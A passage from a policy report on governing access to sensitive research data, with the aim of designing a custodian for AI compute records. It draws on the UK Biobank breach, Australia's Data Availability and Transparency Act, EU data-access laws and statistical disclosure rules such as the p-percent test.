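SACRO, short for Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs, is meant to reduce this workload. Researchers at the University of the West of England, including Ritchie and Green, developed it with several British research environments in a project that began in 2023. SACRO checks each result as the researcher produces it, rather than inspecting a finished file. The researcher uses a slightly altered version of the normal command for making a table or fitting a statistical model. Because the software still has access to the underlying records, it can count how many contribute to each cell and check whether one of them dominates. It then marks the result as passing, failing, or needing a human decision.

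If a table fails, the researcher can have SACRO blank out the risky cells, or ask for an exception and give a reason. The checker later opens the results in a viewer that shows the marks and reasons beside them. This gives most of the routine work to the researcher, who knows the analysis best, and leaves the checker with the doubtful cases. The benefits are plausible, but there is little evidence on how many hours SACRO saves or how many disclosures it misses. It also covers only the commands its developers have adapted, so a person still needs to read an unusual analysis written from scratch.

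UK Biobank plans a more ambitious system, in which an airlock holds each file a researcher wants to remove and an AI-based "decision engine" judges whether the file contains participants' data. That judgment is difficult because a legitimate genetic result can run to millions of rows, one for each genetic variant, so size alone does not distinguish it from a stolen table of patients. Studies of compute use should mostly produce small tables, so a custodian of compute records could reject any large file automatically and have a person read the rest.

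AI models trained inside an environment are harder to check than tables. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee saw a reasonable prospect that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' data to reproduce those data. A checker cannot judge this risk by reading the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Until reliable tests exist, a custodian of compute records would do better to keep trained models inside the environment.

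### How UK Biobank came to have no output check

When UK Biobank opened in 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. The files contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, which required it to keep the data secure, share them with nobody, and delete them when its project ended, after at most three years.

UK Biobank opened its cloud-based Research Analysis Platform to researchers generally in 2021, largely because the volunteers' full genetic sequences were too big for most institutions to store. Researchers could not download the sequences, but they could still download most other data. In mid-2024 UK Biobank adopted a "platform-by-default" policy, which required researchers to work on the platform, with limited exceptions. By the end of August, the platform's supplier had marked every file that UK Biobank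 provided as non-downloadable.

That block covered only the original files. Researchers have to take their results away to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had made, and nobody inspected those files first. A user could open a table of participants, alter it, save it as a new file and download it as if it were a research result. UK Biobank's rules prohibited this, as researchers learned in compulsory training, but the platform could not prevent it.

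The gap was well known. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 that GP records would not go on the platform until output checks were in place. Before the breach, UK Biobank issued a procurement notice for an output checking service, which it planned to start buying in early 2026. In March 2026 the privacy campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

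In the agreement on GP records, NHS England got the missing control as a condition of supplying its data, because it could withhold them. The volunteers' existing data stayed on the platform without that protection. Compute providers would have similar bargaining power to NHS England before they deposit their first records with a custodian, and much less afterwards.

### Three listings on Xianyu

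On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings, from about 100 sellers, that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered help with analysis or already public statistics, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants.

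The first listing advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers, including codes for their diagnoses. UK Biobank's staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots, which the analysts used to trace the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a registered colleague's credentials, exported the data and put them up for sale.

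The second listing described code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot with some participants' coded identifiers. The identifiers belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher there contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and replied that it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank then found that the dataset had gone to another project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's identifiers got into the seller's screenshot.

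An outside contractor obtained an extract of the data in the third listing, and analysts matched it to a project at Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had used a registered researcher's account to export the data.

After the breach became public, a second anonymous informant reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not match the informant's sample to a particular project, but it linked a screenshot in the company's training material to a project at Soochow University.

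Alibaba removed the listings with help from the British and Chinese governments, and set up automatic searches for new ones. UK Biobank banned the institutions it associated with the three listings, except the Shanghai hospital and its partners, which it was still questioning when the committee reported.

One control that worked well throughout was giving each project its own codes for the participants, so that even a partial screenshot could reveal which project it came from. A custodian of compute records could easily do the same by giving every research project different codes for the same customers. Users would know beforehand that the codes would show whose copy had leaked, though the codes would not stop a leak.

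### What the committee could not verify

The committee acknowledged that much of this account came from the institutions under suspicion. UK Biobank had little opportunity to check the lead researchers' explanations for the first and third listings. It did not know who the sellers were, why they acted or who stood to gain. The committee thought its understanding might change.

It is also not certain how the data left. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered the data on the platform and exported them. But the Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data under the older arrangement, and the source of the second listing is unexplained. The platform's supplier had handed over logs going back to mid-2024, which could show how the data left, but staff had only begun to review them and warned that they might be incomplete.

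The committee believed that nobody had bought the data, but this is hard to verify because the dealings are private and sellers deliver files outside the site. The contractor obtained participants' data from one seller, so the offer was real.

The committee was not fully independent. Three of its five members were trustees of UK Biobank, and the other two already sat on its information governance committee. The chair also chaired the audit and risk committee, and the secretary was the general counsel, who had taken part in the response. An outside risk expert who advised the committee observed that UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email. Its searches for exposed data had missed all the listings, and the supplier's monitoring could detect unusual downloads only after they had happened.

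### The copies already outside

The platform could not control the copies that researchers had downloaded since 2012. By mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had received data this way, and about 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026. Around 1,500 institutions had been entitled to download data. About 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting their copies, and about 200 institutions had exemptions to keep downloading after 2024.

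Researchers can also expose these copies through carelessness. Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish their analysis code, and UK Biobank says that during 2025 researchers increasingly included participants' data with the code by accident. UK Biobank introduced daily automated scans of public code sites and suspended access for a major American university over one researcher's handling of the data. The committee preferred to reduce the number of copies, because researchers can't accidentally publish data they don't hold locally.

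A custodian of compute records that offered downloads first and planned to build a secure environment later would have the same problem. Some of its old files would become less sensitive as chips aged, but a list of which companies used which buildings might stay useful to an attacker for years.

### Closure and the nine recommendations

UK Biobank suspended the whole platform on 23 April, at the government's request, shortly before a minister told Parliament about the breach. The shutdown ended analyses that were still running. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers about it and said it expected to reopen in early May. Researchers replied that they might miss deadlines for theses and funded projects. UK Biobank had gone without manual output checks, which it regarded as too labour-intensive, and this led to months in which no one had access.

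By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. Volunteers were angriest about hearing the news from the media first. UK Biobank began emailing them five days after the statement to Parliament and sent the last letters on 7 May.

UK Biobank committed itself to carrying out all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. A standing committee of the board should hear of serious incidents within 24 hours. The full board had learned of this one after a week.
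2. UK Biobank should be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Outside experts should review the security of its data and systems.
4. It should review its access procedures from end to end, including tougher penalties for researchers.
5. A dedicated security team should look for misuse and for data exposed online.
6. Researchers should delete downloaded copies, with audits to confirm it.
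7. An airlock should stop participants' data from leaving the platform, with manual checks first and automated ones later.
8. UK Biobank should commission research, with similar organisations, on how easily someone could re-identify participants.
9. The board should reconsider how much risk it is willing to accept.

The seventh recommendation addresses how the data probably got out, and the sixth addresses what may be the larger remaining exposure. The eighth is in some tension with the committee's own conclusions. The committee judged the harm from the breach to be limited partly because re-identification was unlikely, yet it recommended more research because of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in the subject.

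The committee was also too confident when it said an output check would make a repeat of the incident impossible. The check would catch an ordinary table of patients in a results folder, but it might miss data that a skilled user had disguised, and it can't stop someone from photographing a screen.

### The conditions for reopening

In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank set three conditions over the summer for a return to the platform. First, outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, that downloads were possible only through an airlock, and that uploads were similarly controlled. Second, the public bodies that supply health records had to be satisfied. Third, each project and its institution had to be up to date with training, annual reports and the deletion of old data.

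The last condition gives a university a reason to chase a professor who never confirmed deleting a file, because its other research groups will have to wait for access. Inoue and Viberg Johansson recommend this kind of link between technical safeguards and institutional accountability. The drawback is that it also penalises researchers who followed every rule.

In *UKB-RAP*, a notice to researchers, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), announced a phased reopening from September. At first, users would be able to analyse data but not take any results away. A manual output check with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and an automated one by early 2027. The committee's more detailed timetable had the AI decision engine ready only between April and June 2027. Reopening without releasing results is a sensible interim arrangement because it allows work to resume before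 the output checks are in place.

The platform had not reopened by the end of September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, Collins announced on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening", but it is unclear whether any researchers had regained access by early December.

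### Which controls failed, and which were never there

UK Biobank had described its access arrangements in terms of the Five Safes. The table compares its version with what happened.

| Control | What UK Biobank relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approval for health research in the public interest | Approval worked as designed, but could not stop misuse by people outside the project |
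| People | Background checks, sanctions screening and training | Failed in at least two cases, when unregistered people used registered accounts |
| Settings | A security contract, and from 2024 a platform that blocked downloads of original files | Only partly in place, since altered copies could leave and older copies were already outside |
| Data | No names, and separate codes for each project | Held as far as anyone knows, and helped to trace the source |
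| Outputs | A review of researchers' publications | Never in place as a check before files left |

The entry for outputs shows how an organisation can adopt the framework and still lack one of its main protections. UK Biobank listed its review of publications as "safe outputs". Staff compared each paper with the approved project and checked its list of authors. This helps find research outside the agreed purpose, but it would not catch someone who sells a stolen data table without publishing anything. The "safe settings" label also overstated the protection, because for years it meant a contract about the researcher's own computer.

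Vetting relied on only vetted people logging in, and allowing downloads without an output check relied on everyone who logged in being trustworthy. Once an unregistered person had a working account, neither condition held and no later control remained. An output check would probably have stopped the ordinary table files in this case, regardless of who was logged in. OpenSAFELY's design would probably have stopped them too, because someone using a borrowed account there still cannot open a table of patients.

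Removing names protected the volunteers because a stranger who buys one anonymous row out of 500,000 would struggle to work out whose it is. It would do much less to protect a few dozen large compute customers, so for compute records the output check has to exist before the first user logs in. The custodian's founding rules could make that check a condition of receiving any records, as NHS England did for GP data, and require the environment to block all exports automatically whenever no qualified checker is on duty.

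## How do tiered access schemes decide who sees which data?

Tiered access reserves trusted research environments for users who need detailed records and offers everyone else simpler access. These environments are expensive to run and slow to use, and many people who want confidential data do not need one. Checks on who the users are, what they want the data for and where they work become stricter as the data becomes more detailed, as in Green and Ritchie's comparison of open data, licensed downloads and controlled use.

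Australia and the European Union have both written tiered access into law. Their laws differ most in who may refuse a request. Australian government agencies hardly ever use their country's law, which shows that a careful rule can fail without any data leaking.

### What a tier has to fix

To define a tier, someone has to make four decisions. Leaving any of them open can undo the other three.

| Decision | Example with compute records | What can go wrong if the rule omits it |
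|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | Staff of accredited universities | Anyone who writes "research" on the form gets in |
| Allowed purposes | Studies of who can afford large-scale AI | An approved agency uses research data to choose whom to investigate |
| Data fields | Month, region and chip-hours, without names | An approved user asks for the whole file |
| Form of access | Analysis on the custodian's server | The user downloads a copy that nobody can recall |

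UK Biobank's early arrangement had the first three but was weak on the fourth. The laws below specify in some detail who may use data and for what purposes, but mostly leave the choice of data fields to whoever approves each project.

### Australia's Act of 2022

Australia's *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* lets federal agencies share data even where secrecy provisions in other laws would prohibit it. Under the Act, the agency that controls the data is its "data custodian", but it collected the data for its own work and is not a neutral third party.

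Only government bodies and Australian universities can apply to become accredited users. The Act excludes the federal police and the intelligence agencies altogether, along with several watchdogs, such as the Ombudsman and the National Audit Office.

An accredited user may receive data for three purposes: delivering government services, informing government policy and programs, and research and development. The Act rules out national security and enforcement-related purposes, which include detecting or investigating an offence, surveillance or monitoring, gathering intelligence, and preparing for court. Each sharing agreement must name its purposes and prohibit all others.

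The scheme therefore excludes security agencies both because they can't be accredited and because their purposes aren't permitted. A department that both pays benefits and pursues overpayments can be accredited, so only the purpose limit restricts it. The National Data Commissioner, who regulates the scheme, uses timing to separate service delivery from enforcement. Using shared data to check whether someone qualifies for a benefit is service delivery if it happens before the first payment, but probably enforcement if it happens afterwards.

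The Act also makes an exception for projects that relate to enforcement or security "only in a general way", provided nobody carries out an enforcement activity. The version that passed therefore keeps the loophole Culnane and Rubinstein noticed in the draft, through which an agency could use research on compliance to choose its targets.

The Act limits users to the data reasonably necessary for the purpose, rather than to a fixed list of fields, and sets extra conditions for personal information. Researchers may receive information about named people only if those people consent, or if the project cannot proceed without the information, the public interest justifies sharing it, and one of several listed circumstances applies. One such circumstance is access through an accredited intermediary, which keeps the data on its own systems and admits only named, suitably qualified individuals.

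Every project must also satisfy five principles, for project, people, setting, data and output, which are the Five Safes renamed. The parties must apply each principle so that all five together leave the risks "appropriately mitigated". Parliament adopted the framework much as its inventor describes it, as a judgement about all five together with no minimum score. It also made recklessly sharing data without authority punishable by up to five years in prison. An official might well hesitate to approve a request when the test depends on judgement and getting it wrong could mean prison.

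Refusing a request is much easier. An agency can refuse for any reason, and the applicant cannot have the decision reviewed. The agency must still consider the request within a reasonable period and explain a refusal in writing within 28 days of the decision. If several agencies control the same data, any one of them can veto the request.

### A rule that agencies went round

The Act required a review after three years. The economist Stephen King, a member of the Productivity Commission (an official advisory body), carried it out, and the government tabled the report in Parliament on 3 March 2026, according to *To share or not to share, DAT is the question* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Maddocks. The report, the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), found that the Act had not achieved its objectives.

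By 30 September 2025, there were 40 accredited organisations. They had made 37 requests under the Act through the Commissioner's online system since June 2022. Agencies had registered eight sharing agreements, all between federal bodies and all for building one dataset, the National Disability Data Asset. Agencies had agreed to no other requests. Those building the disability dataset said they would stop using the Act for it because using the Act was too difficult. The Commissioner's office had about 40 permanent staff.

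Meanwhile, 19 federal agencies surveyed in June 2024 reported over 11,000 data-sharing agreements outside the Act. The comparison is rough, because the survey was informal and voluntary, some agreements predated the Act, and one agreement may cover far more data than another. But the gap is so large that agencies almost certainly preferred to share data outside the Act.

King blames the combination of a complicated procedure and agencies' freedom not to use it. The Act and its two codes contain just under 70 requirements for a sharing agreement, many of which apply only to certain kinds of project, so agencies first have to work out which ones apply to theirs. Most large agencies already had their own legal powers and systems for sharing data. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, saw little need for another route. Monash University reported that its researchers had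 waited three months on several requests under the Act before being told to start again under the agency's own procedure.

Agencies also had little to gain from agreeing to share data, because the benefits go mostly to the researcher and the public, while the agency pays for the work and takes the blame if something goes wrong. King thinks agencies have become more cautious since 2017, after several large data breaches and a royal commission into Robodebt, a government scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts.

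Accreditation was supposed to reassure agencies, but some repeated security checks that the Commissioner's office had already done. Monash said that agencies refused to use its accredited secure environment and sent its researchers to a different one. The list of eligible users also excludes the Melbourne medical research institute that runs GenV, a study in which nearly 125,000 people have consented to researchers linking their data. The institute cannot apply under the Act because it is neither a government body nor a university.

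Some of this restriction was deliberate. Labor, then in opposition, had pressed for a narrower scope and stronger safeguards, according to iTnews' *Government data sharing law falls flat*. Parliament removed private and foreign organisations from the scheme and added privacy protections. Each of those choices is defensible on its own, and King would keep private companies out for now to preserve public trust.

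Data still moved outside the Act, under thousands of agreements that appear in no central register. The Act's own public register listed eight. A custodian of compute records could be bypassed in the same way. If a regulator can demand the same records directly from a provider, under an older power with fewer conditions, it has little reason to go through the custodian. The custodian's rules would then look strict but cover very little of the access to those records.

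### What the review would change

King made 15 recommendations and called the first three essential. King wants Parliament to amend the Act to give agencies a clear path for sharing data, and to replace the detailed procedure with principles. Agencies should agree to requests by default and refuse only in limited circumstances, subject to review. Without these changes, King would let the Act lapse.

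The second recommendation can fit with the case for fixed rules on named records, because the Department of Finance review separates the limits on sharing from the procedure. King would simplify the paperwork and leave the bans on sharing data for enforcement and national security mostly unchanged. A custodian could likewise keep to a short, closed list of purposes without attaching 70 conditions to each agreement. Neither King's default of agreeing to share nor Ritchie's "default-open" attitude would suit a custodian, because King bases that default on the idea that government agencies hold data on behalf of the public.

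King also suggests loosening the limits so that an official who comes across a possible breach while delivering a service can notify the relevant authority, which would then have to get its evidence elsewhere. This is more workable than expecting officials to forget what they have seen, but the tip itself comes from the data, and someone may be investigated because of it. The National Indigenous Australians Agency warned that trust would fall unless agencies worked out openly how they would handle such cases.

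The other was a power for the minister to authorise sharing that the Act otherwise forbids, if it was in the national interest. The health department opposed this draft recommendation, and another submission objected that "national interest" was an elastic term. King kept the proposal in the final report as a suggestion, with possible safeguards such as a time limit and a parliamentary veto.

The Act expires on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament amends it. The government's response to the review was under consideration in March 2026, according to the Department of Finance's briefing *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act Review* (2026). An undated notice from the Office of the National Data Commissioner, *Statutory review of the DAT Act*, gives the same status. With less than four months left, it is unclear whether the Act will be reformed, extended as it stands or allowed to lapse.

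### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act took the decision about who gets access away from the data holder. Its Article 40 covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that before the law, independent researchers either worked in a legal grey zone, where a platform might retaliate against them, or depended on the platform's cooperation.

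Article 40 has two tiers for researchers. The lower one covers data already publicly accessible on the platform, such as posts and how often people have shared them. Researchers apply directly to the company. They need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

The upper tier covers internal data, such as data on how a recommendation system chooses what to show. Only vetted researchers can get this data. They must belong to a research organisation, meet the conditions of the lower tier, show that they need the data they request, and promise to publish their results free of charge. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and what platforms do to reduce those risks. In its guide *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, Ireland's media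 regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asks researchers to consider whether public data would meet their needs before they apply for vetted status. This is a sensible step for any tiered scheme because it reserves the upper tier for questions that need it.

A separate paragraph of Article 40 lets the authorities demand data to check whether a platform is complying with the law. Enforcement officials therefore have their own route to the data, with its own conditions, and do not have to request it as researchers. Australia's Act bans sharing data for enforcement, so agencies have to arrange that under other laws.

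The Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, in the EU country where a platform is established decides who becomes a vetted researcher. For many of the largest platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes a first assessment before the platform's coordinator makes the final decision.

Once the coordinator sends the company a request, the company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request, such as providing different data. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide, and can still order the release even if the company has claimed that the data contains trade secrets.

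The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a set of rules made under the main law. *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that the act defines how platforms must share the data and what platforms and authorities must publish to support requests. Publication matters because outsiders cannot easily request a data field they don't know exists. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act data access under Digital Services Act* (2025), the coordinators also agreed on common tools and deadlines, so that a researcher should get similar treatment in different countries.

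These rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers who had spent 18 months in a pilot with EU officials conclude that significant barriers remain in practice. Theirs is the best early account of the problems. They know the procedure well, but they wrote within about two months of its start, so they could not judge how coordinators would handle a steady flow of requests. It is still unclear how many vetted researchers have received internal data, or how often companies have successfully objected on trade-secret grounds.

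The evidence is firmer for the lower tier, which covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. X resisted even though this tier holds the least sensitive information, so compute providers and large AI developers would probably resist at least as hard over records that competitors have never seen.

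### Health data in Europe

The European Union's European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, has the most complete set of written tiers of the three. It covers 17 categories of health data, from medical records to wellness apps, and requires most organisations that hold such data to make it available for reuse. Each country must have a health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications. Most of the duties apply only from March 2029, so nobody yet knows how well the scheme works.

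The regulation allows data to be used for only six purposes. Only public bodies or those acting for them may use data for the first three, which are public health, policymaking and regulation in the health sector, and official statistics. Anyone who qualifies may apply to use data for the other three, which are teaching, scientific research, and improving patients' care. Research includes developing products and training AI systems, so a drug company can apply.

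A second list sets out prohibited uses. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people the data describe, to refuse those people insurance or offer them worse terms, or to advertise. Nor may anyone use the data to develop harmful products, such as illicit drugs and weapons, or for activities that conflict with national ethical rules. Both lists are useful because a project can have an allowed purpose and still include a prohibited use. For example, an insurer might fund genuine research on heart disease and then raise premiums for the groups the research identifies.

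The ban on harmful decisions, however, protects people but not companies, so it would not by itself prevent a medicines regulator from using the data against a manufacturer. Compute records are mainly about companies, and a custodian that copied this list for them would leave out the protection those companies would want most.

Applicants can ask for two forms of access. Under a health data request, the access body does the analysis and returns an anonymised statistical answer, and the applicant never sees the records. Under a data permit, named individuals analyse the records in a secure processing environment, which is essentially a trusted research environment. If an application does not meet the conditions for a permit, the access body may offer a statistical answer instead.

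The permit states which data the user may see, for what purpose and for how long, and who may log in. It can last up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The access body must check every download and release only non-personal data, which is the control that UK Biobank lacked. It must also keep access logs for at least a year and arrange regular audits, including by outsiders.

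The download check looks for personal data, so it can miss a trade secret revealed by, for example, a table of one manufacturer's sales. Under separate rules in the regulation, the data holder must say which parts of a dataset are sensitive and justify protecting them, and the access body decides what protection is necessary. If the access body cannot satisfactorily address a serious risk to trade secrets, it must refuse access and explain why to the applicant.

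Even closed lists need interpretation. "Scientific research related to health" could describe a cancer trial or a food company's study of what makes people snack. In June 2026, TEHDAS2, a European project that helps countries prepare for the rules, published guidance on such questions in its *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026). The first draft dates from April 2025, so it took more than a year to settle how officials should read lists that already had legal force.

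### Conditions that a computer can read

Geneticists have tried to reduce this work by turning conditions into codes. The Data Use Ontology is a standard vocabulary of about two dozen terms for the permitted uses of genomic data, maintained by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body. Some terms describe the broad permission, such as general research, health research only, or research on a particular disease. Others add conditions, such as restricting use to non-profit organisations, a region or a named institution, or requiring ethics approval, a time limit or publication of the results.

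Suppose patients consented to non-profit research on diabetes. The data holder tags the dataset with the code for disease-specific research, the standard code for diabetes, and the non-profit condition. A university applies to study type 2 diabetes and describes its project with the same codes. Software can match the two because the disease catalogue lists type 2 diabetes as a kind of diabetes. It can also reject an application from a company or one to study asthma. Because every institution uses the same codes, a researcher can also search many collections at once for data available for a particular use.

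The codes work less well when it is unclear whether a project falls within a given purpose. For example, a person has to decide whether a study of obesity counts as diabetes research. Software also cannot determine whether applicants have described their project honestly or will keep to that description.

Of the four decisions that define a tier, the vocabulary covers purposes well and users partly. It has no standard way to state that a user may see months but not days, or may work only on the holder's server. It also lacks terms for a numerical threshold or an event that makes a release compulsory. A custodian of compute records could borrow the method for research applications, where a shared list of purposes would save time and make decisions easier to compare. The custodian would need other terms for a rule that depends on how much compute a customer has used.

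### Who can refuse

The three laws give the data holder very different powers.

| | Australia's 2022 Act | Digital Services Act, internal data | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency that controls the data | The coordinator where the platform is established | A national health data access body |
| What the data holder can do | Refuse for any reason | Ask for changes, on two grounds | Identify trade secrets and justify protecting them |
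| Who else can prevent access | Any other agency with control of the same data | The coordinator can end access if the researcher no longer qualifies | Patients can opt out, with some exceptions for public bodies |
| Time allowed | A "reasonable period" | 15 days for the company to object, then 15 for the coordinator to answer | Three months for a permit decision, or up to six if extended |

Australia's figures are a reason not to give the holder an unlimited veto. The veto may not have been the only cause of the failure, since the Act was also hard to use, but King expects the problem to persist as long as the discretion does. Delay can have the same effect as a refusal, because a researcher's funding may run out before the agency decides. Agencies took 39 days on average to assess requests under the Act, but two of them averaged 79 and 111 days.

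Moving the decision to a public authority solves that problem, but companies then depend on the authority to protect them, and it may be part of a government that wants the data. The health regulation tries to deal with this by requiring access bodies to avoid conflicts of interest and to separate the staff who assess applications from those who prepare the data. Access bodies must also publish every permit and refusal within 30 working days, with reasons for the refusals.

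A patient can opt out of the European Health Data Space without giving a reason, because a study of millions of people can usually do without one of them. A large AI developer could not have the same right over its compute records. If the three biggest customers opted out, a regulator would lose the records it most needed and could learn little about where most of the computing power had gone. To protect those companies, the rules would instead need narrow conditions for release and a way to challenge a decision, with a deadline for each step.

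## Can totals on compute be published when a few firms hold most of it?

A custodian can publish a total safely only if no company can use it to work out a rival's figure. Where two or three firms own most of the large clusters, many regional totals will fail that test, and some national ones may too. Statistical offices have long faced the same problem in industries with few producers. Their rules also work for compute, although AI companies tend to know more about one another than the offices assume companies do.

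### Why removing names does so little

A chip count alone may be enough to identify a large customer, and a location makes it easier. If a row with no name shows 200,000 advanced chips at one site in a rural Texas county, the size narrows the possible owners to a handful, and local permits or an announcement to investors will usually identify the right one.

Publishing only a total hides each company's usage from most readers, but not from the other companies in the total. If only two companies operate in a region, either can subtract its own usage from the total to get the other's exactly. Output checkers in a trusted research environment look for this problem in researchers' tables. A custodian has to look for it in its own tables too, because competitors will read them.

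### Three rules from business statistics

The simplest rule is to publish a total only if it covers a minimum number of firms, often three, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's exactly. But this rule ignores size, so it treats a region with one giant firm and two tiny ones the same as a region with three equal firms.

A dominance rule takes firms' size into account. The office withholds a total if the largest *n* firms make up more than *k* per cent of it. The office chooses *n* and *k* beforehand.

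Under the p-percent rule, the office works out how closely one contributor could estimate another's figure, and withholds the total if the estimate would fall within *p* per cent of the truth. It needs to test only the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest, because every other estimate has a bigger percentage error. If *T* is the total, *x*₁ the largest figure and *x*₂ the second largest, the total fails when

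(*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂) / *x*₁ < *p* / 100

The table applies the rule, with *p* = 10, to two imaginary regions that each use 100 units of compute.

| Region | Each firm's units | Second firm's estimate of the largest | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70, 27, 2, 1 | 100 − 27 = 73 | 4.3% too high | Fails |
| South | 60, 22, 10, 5, 3 | 100 − 22 = 78 | 30% too high | Passes |

North's two small firms together hold only 3 units, too little to hide the largest firm's figure, while South's three smaller firms hold 18.

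A minimum of three contributors would allow North's total to be published, because North has four. A dominance rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 75 would also allow it, because the largest firm holds 70%. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 85, the rule would block North's total, where the top two firms hold 97%, but allow South's, where they hold 82%. The p-percent rule suits a custodian best because it measures the harm directly.

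### What rivals already know

The p-percent rule assumes that the second-largest firm knows only the total and its own figure, which is optimistic for compute. Suppose the second firm in South follows the industry closely and can estimate the smaller firms' combined 18 units to within 30%, or between 12.6 and 23.4. Subtracting that range and its own 22 units from 100 puts the largest firm between 54.6 and 65.4, within 9% of the true figure. South's total would then fail too. The prior-posterior rule, a stricter version of the test, allows for such knowledge, and a custodian of compute records should use it.

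Companies' own announcements can also undo the protection. Statistical offices sometimes publish a total that fails the disclosure test, provided the exposed firm agrees. If the largest firm in North consented, the total would still give the second firm some protection, because the largest firm would estimate the second firm's 27 units as 30, which is 11% too high. But if the largest firm then told investors that it uses 70 units, the firm with 2 units could subtract that figure and its own from the total of 100 and get 28, within 4% of the true figure. A custodian therefore has to consider what companies are likely to announce, because it cannot take back a total it has published.

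Offices often keep the value of *p* secret because knowing it helps an attacker a little. If South's second firm knows that *p* is 10, it can infer that the smaller firms hold at least a tenth as much as the largest. That lowers its upper limit for the largest firm from 78 to about 71. If outsiders are supposed to check a custodian's rules, the custodian should publish *p* anyway and choose a higher value to compensate.

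### What the remedies cost

When a total fails, the custodian can publish something vaguer, later or not at all.

| Remedy | What the custodian does with North's total | What a policymaker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Wider regions | Combines North with a neighbour | Sight of which local grid or water supply is under strain |
| Ranges | Publishes "50 to 150" | Warning of growth, since use could rise by half without changing the range |
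| Delay | Publishes 100 two years later | Figures recent enough to guide a decision about new power lines |
| Added noise | Adds or subtracts a random amount, up to 7 units or more | Small changes from year to year |
| Suppression | Leaves North blank | Any figure for a region where one firm dominates, and probably for another region as well |

Widening the region works well if other companies own the clusters in the neighbouring region. If the firms there use 40, 30 and 20 units, the combined total is 190. The firm with 40 would subtract its own use and estimate the largest firm's at 150, more than twice the true 70. But if the same two companies dominate both regions, the combined total will probably fail as well. This could well happen with compute, because the biggest companies build in many places.

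Suppressing one figure usually means suppressing at least one more. If the custodian publishes a national total and the totals for every region except North, a reader can work out North's total by subtraction. The custodian therefore has to withhold a second region's total, even though it may have passed the test on its own.

Delaying publication doesn't change the result of the p-percent test, but it can make the exposed figure less valuable to competitors. The scale of a training run matters less to them once the model is on sale. For most energy and industrial policy, a range published promptly is probably more useful than an exact figure published two years late.

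### The European database

The European Union has collected data from individual data centres since 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report every year on each data centre whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, enough for a few hundred AI chips. The report includes the site's owner, municipality, electricity and water use, reused heat, server capacity and data traffic. It does not include who the customers are or what they run, so it is less sensitive than most compute records.

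The public sees only figures for whole countries and for the EU. These include the number of reporting data centres, how many fall into each size class, and their total installed power, energy use and water use. The database also gives average efficiency. It breaks a country's average down by type or size of data centre only if the category contains at least three centres. National governments can see the individual reports from their own territory, and the Commission can see all of them, but Article 5(5) requires both to keep them confidential.

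These disclosure rules are weak. The minimum of three applies to data centres, not companies, so one operator could own all three. It also covers only those breakdowns, so if a country had two reporting operators, each could subtract its own electricity use from the national total to find the other's.

The regulation also adds to the problem by weighting each data centre's efficiency by its energy use. One standard measure is power usage effectiveness, the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use. Suppose three data centres use 90, 5 and 5 units of energy, and score 1.2, 1.5 and 1.5. The published average is 1.23, which is close to the largest data centre's score of 1.2. A custodian copying this design should count companies and also test for dominance.

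### Who wrote the secrecy clause?

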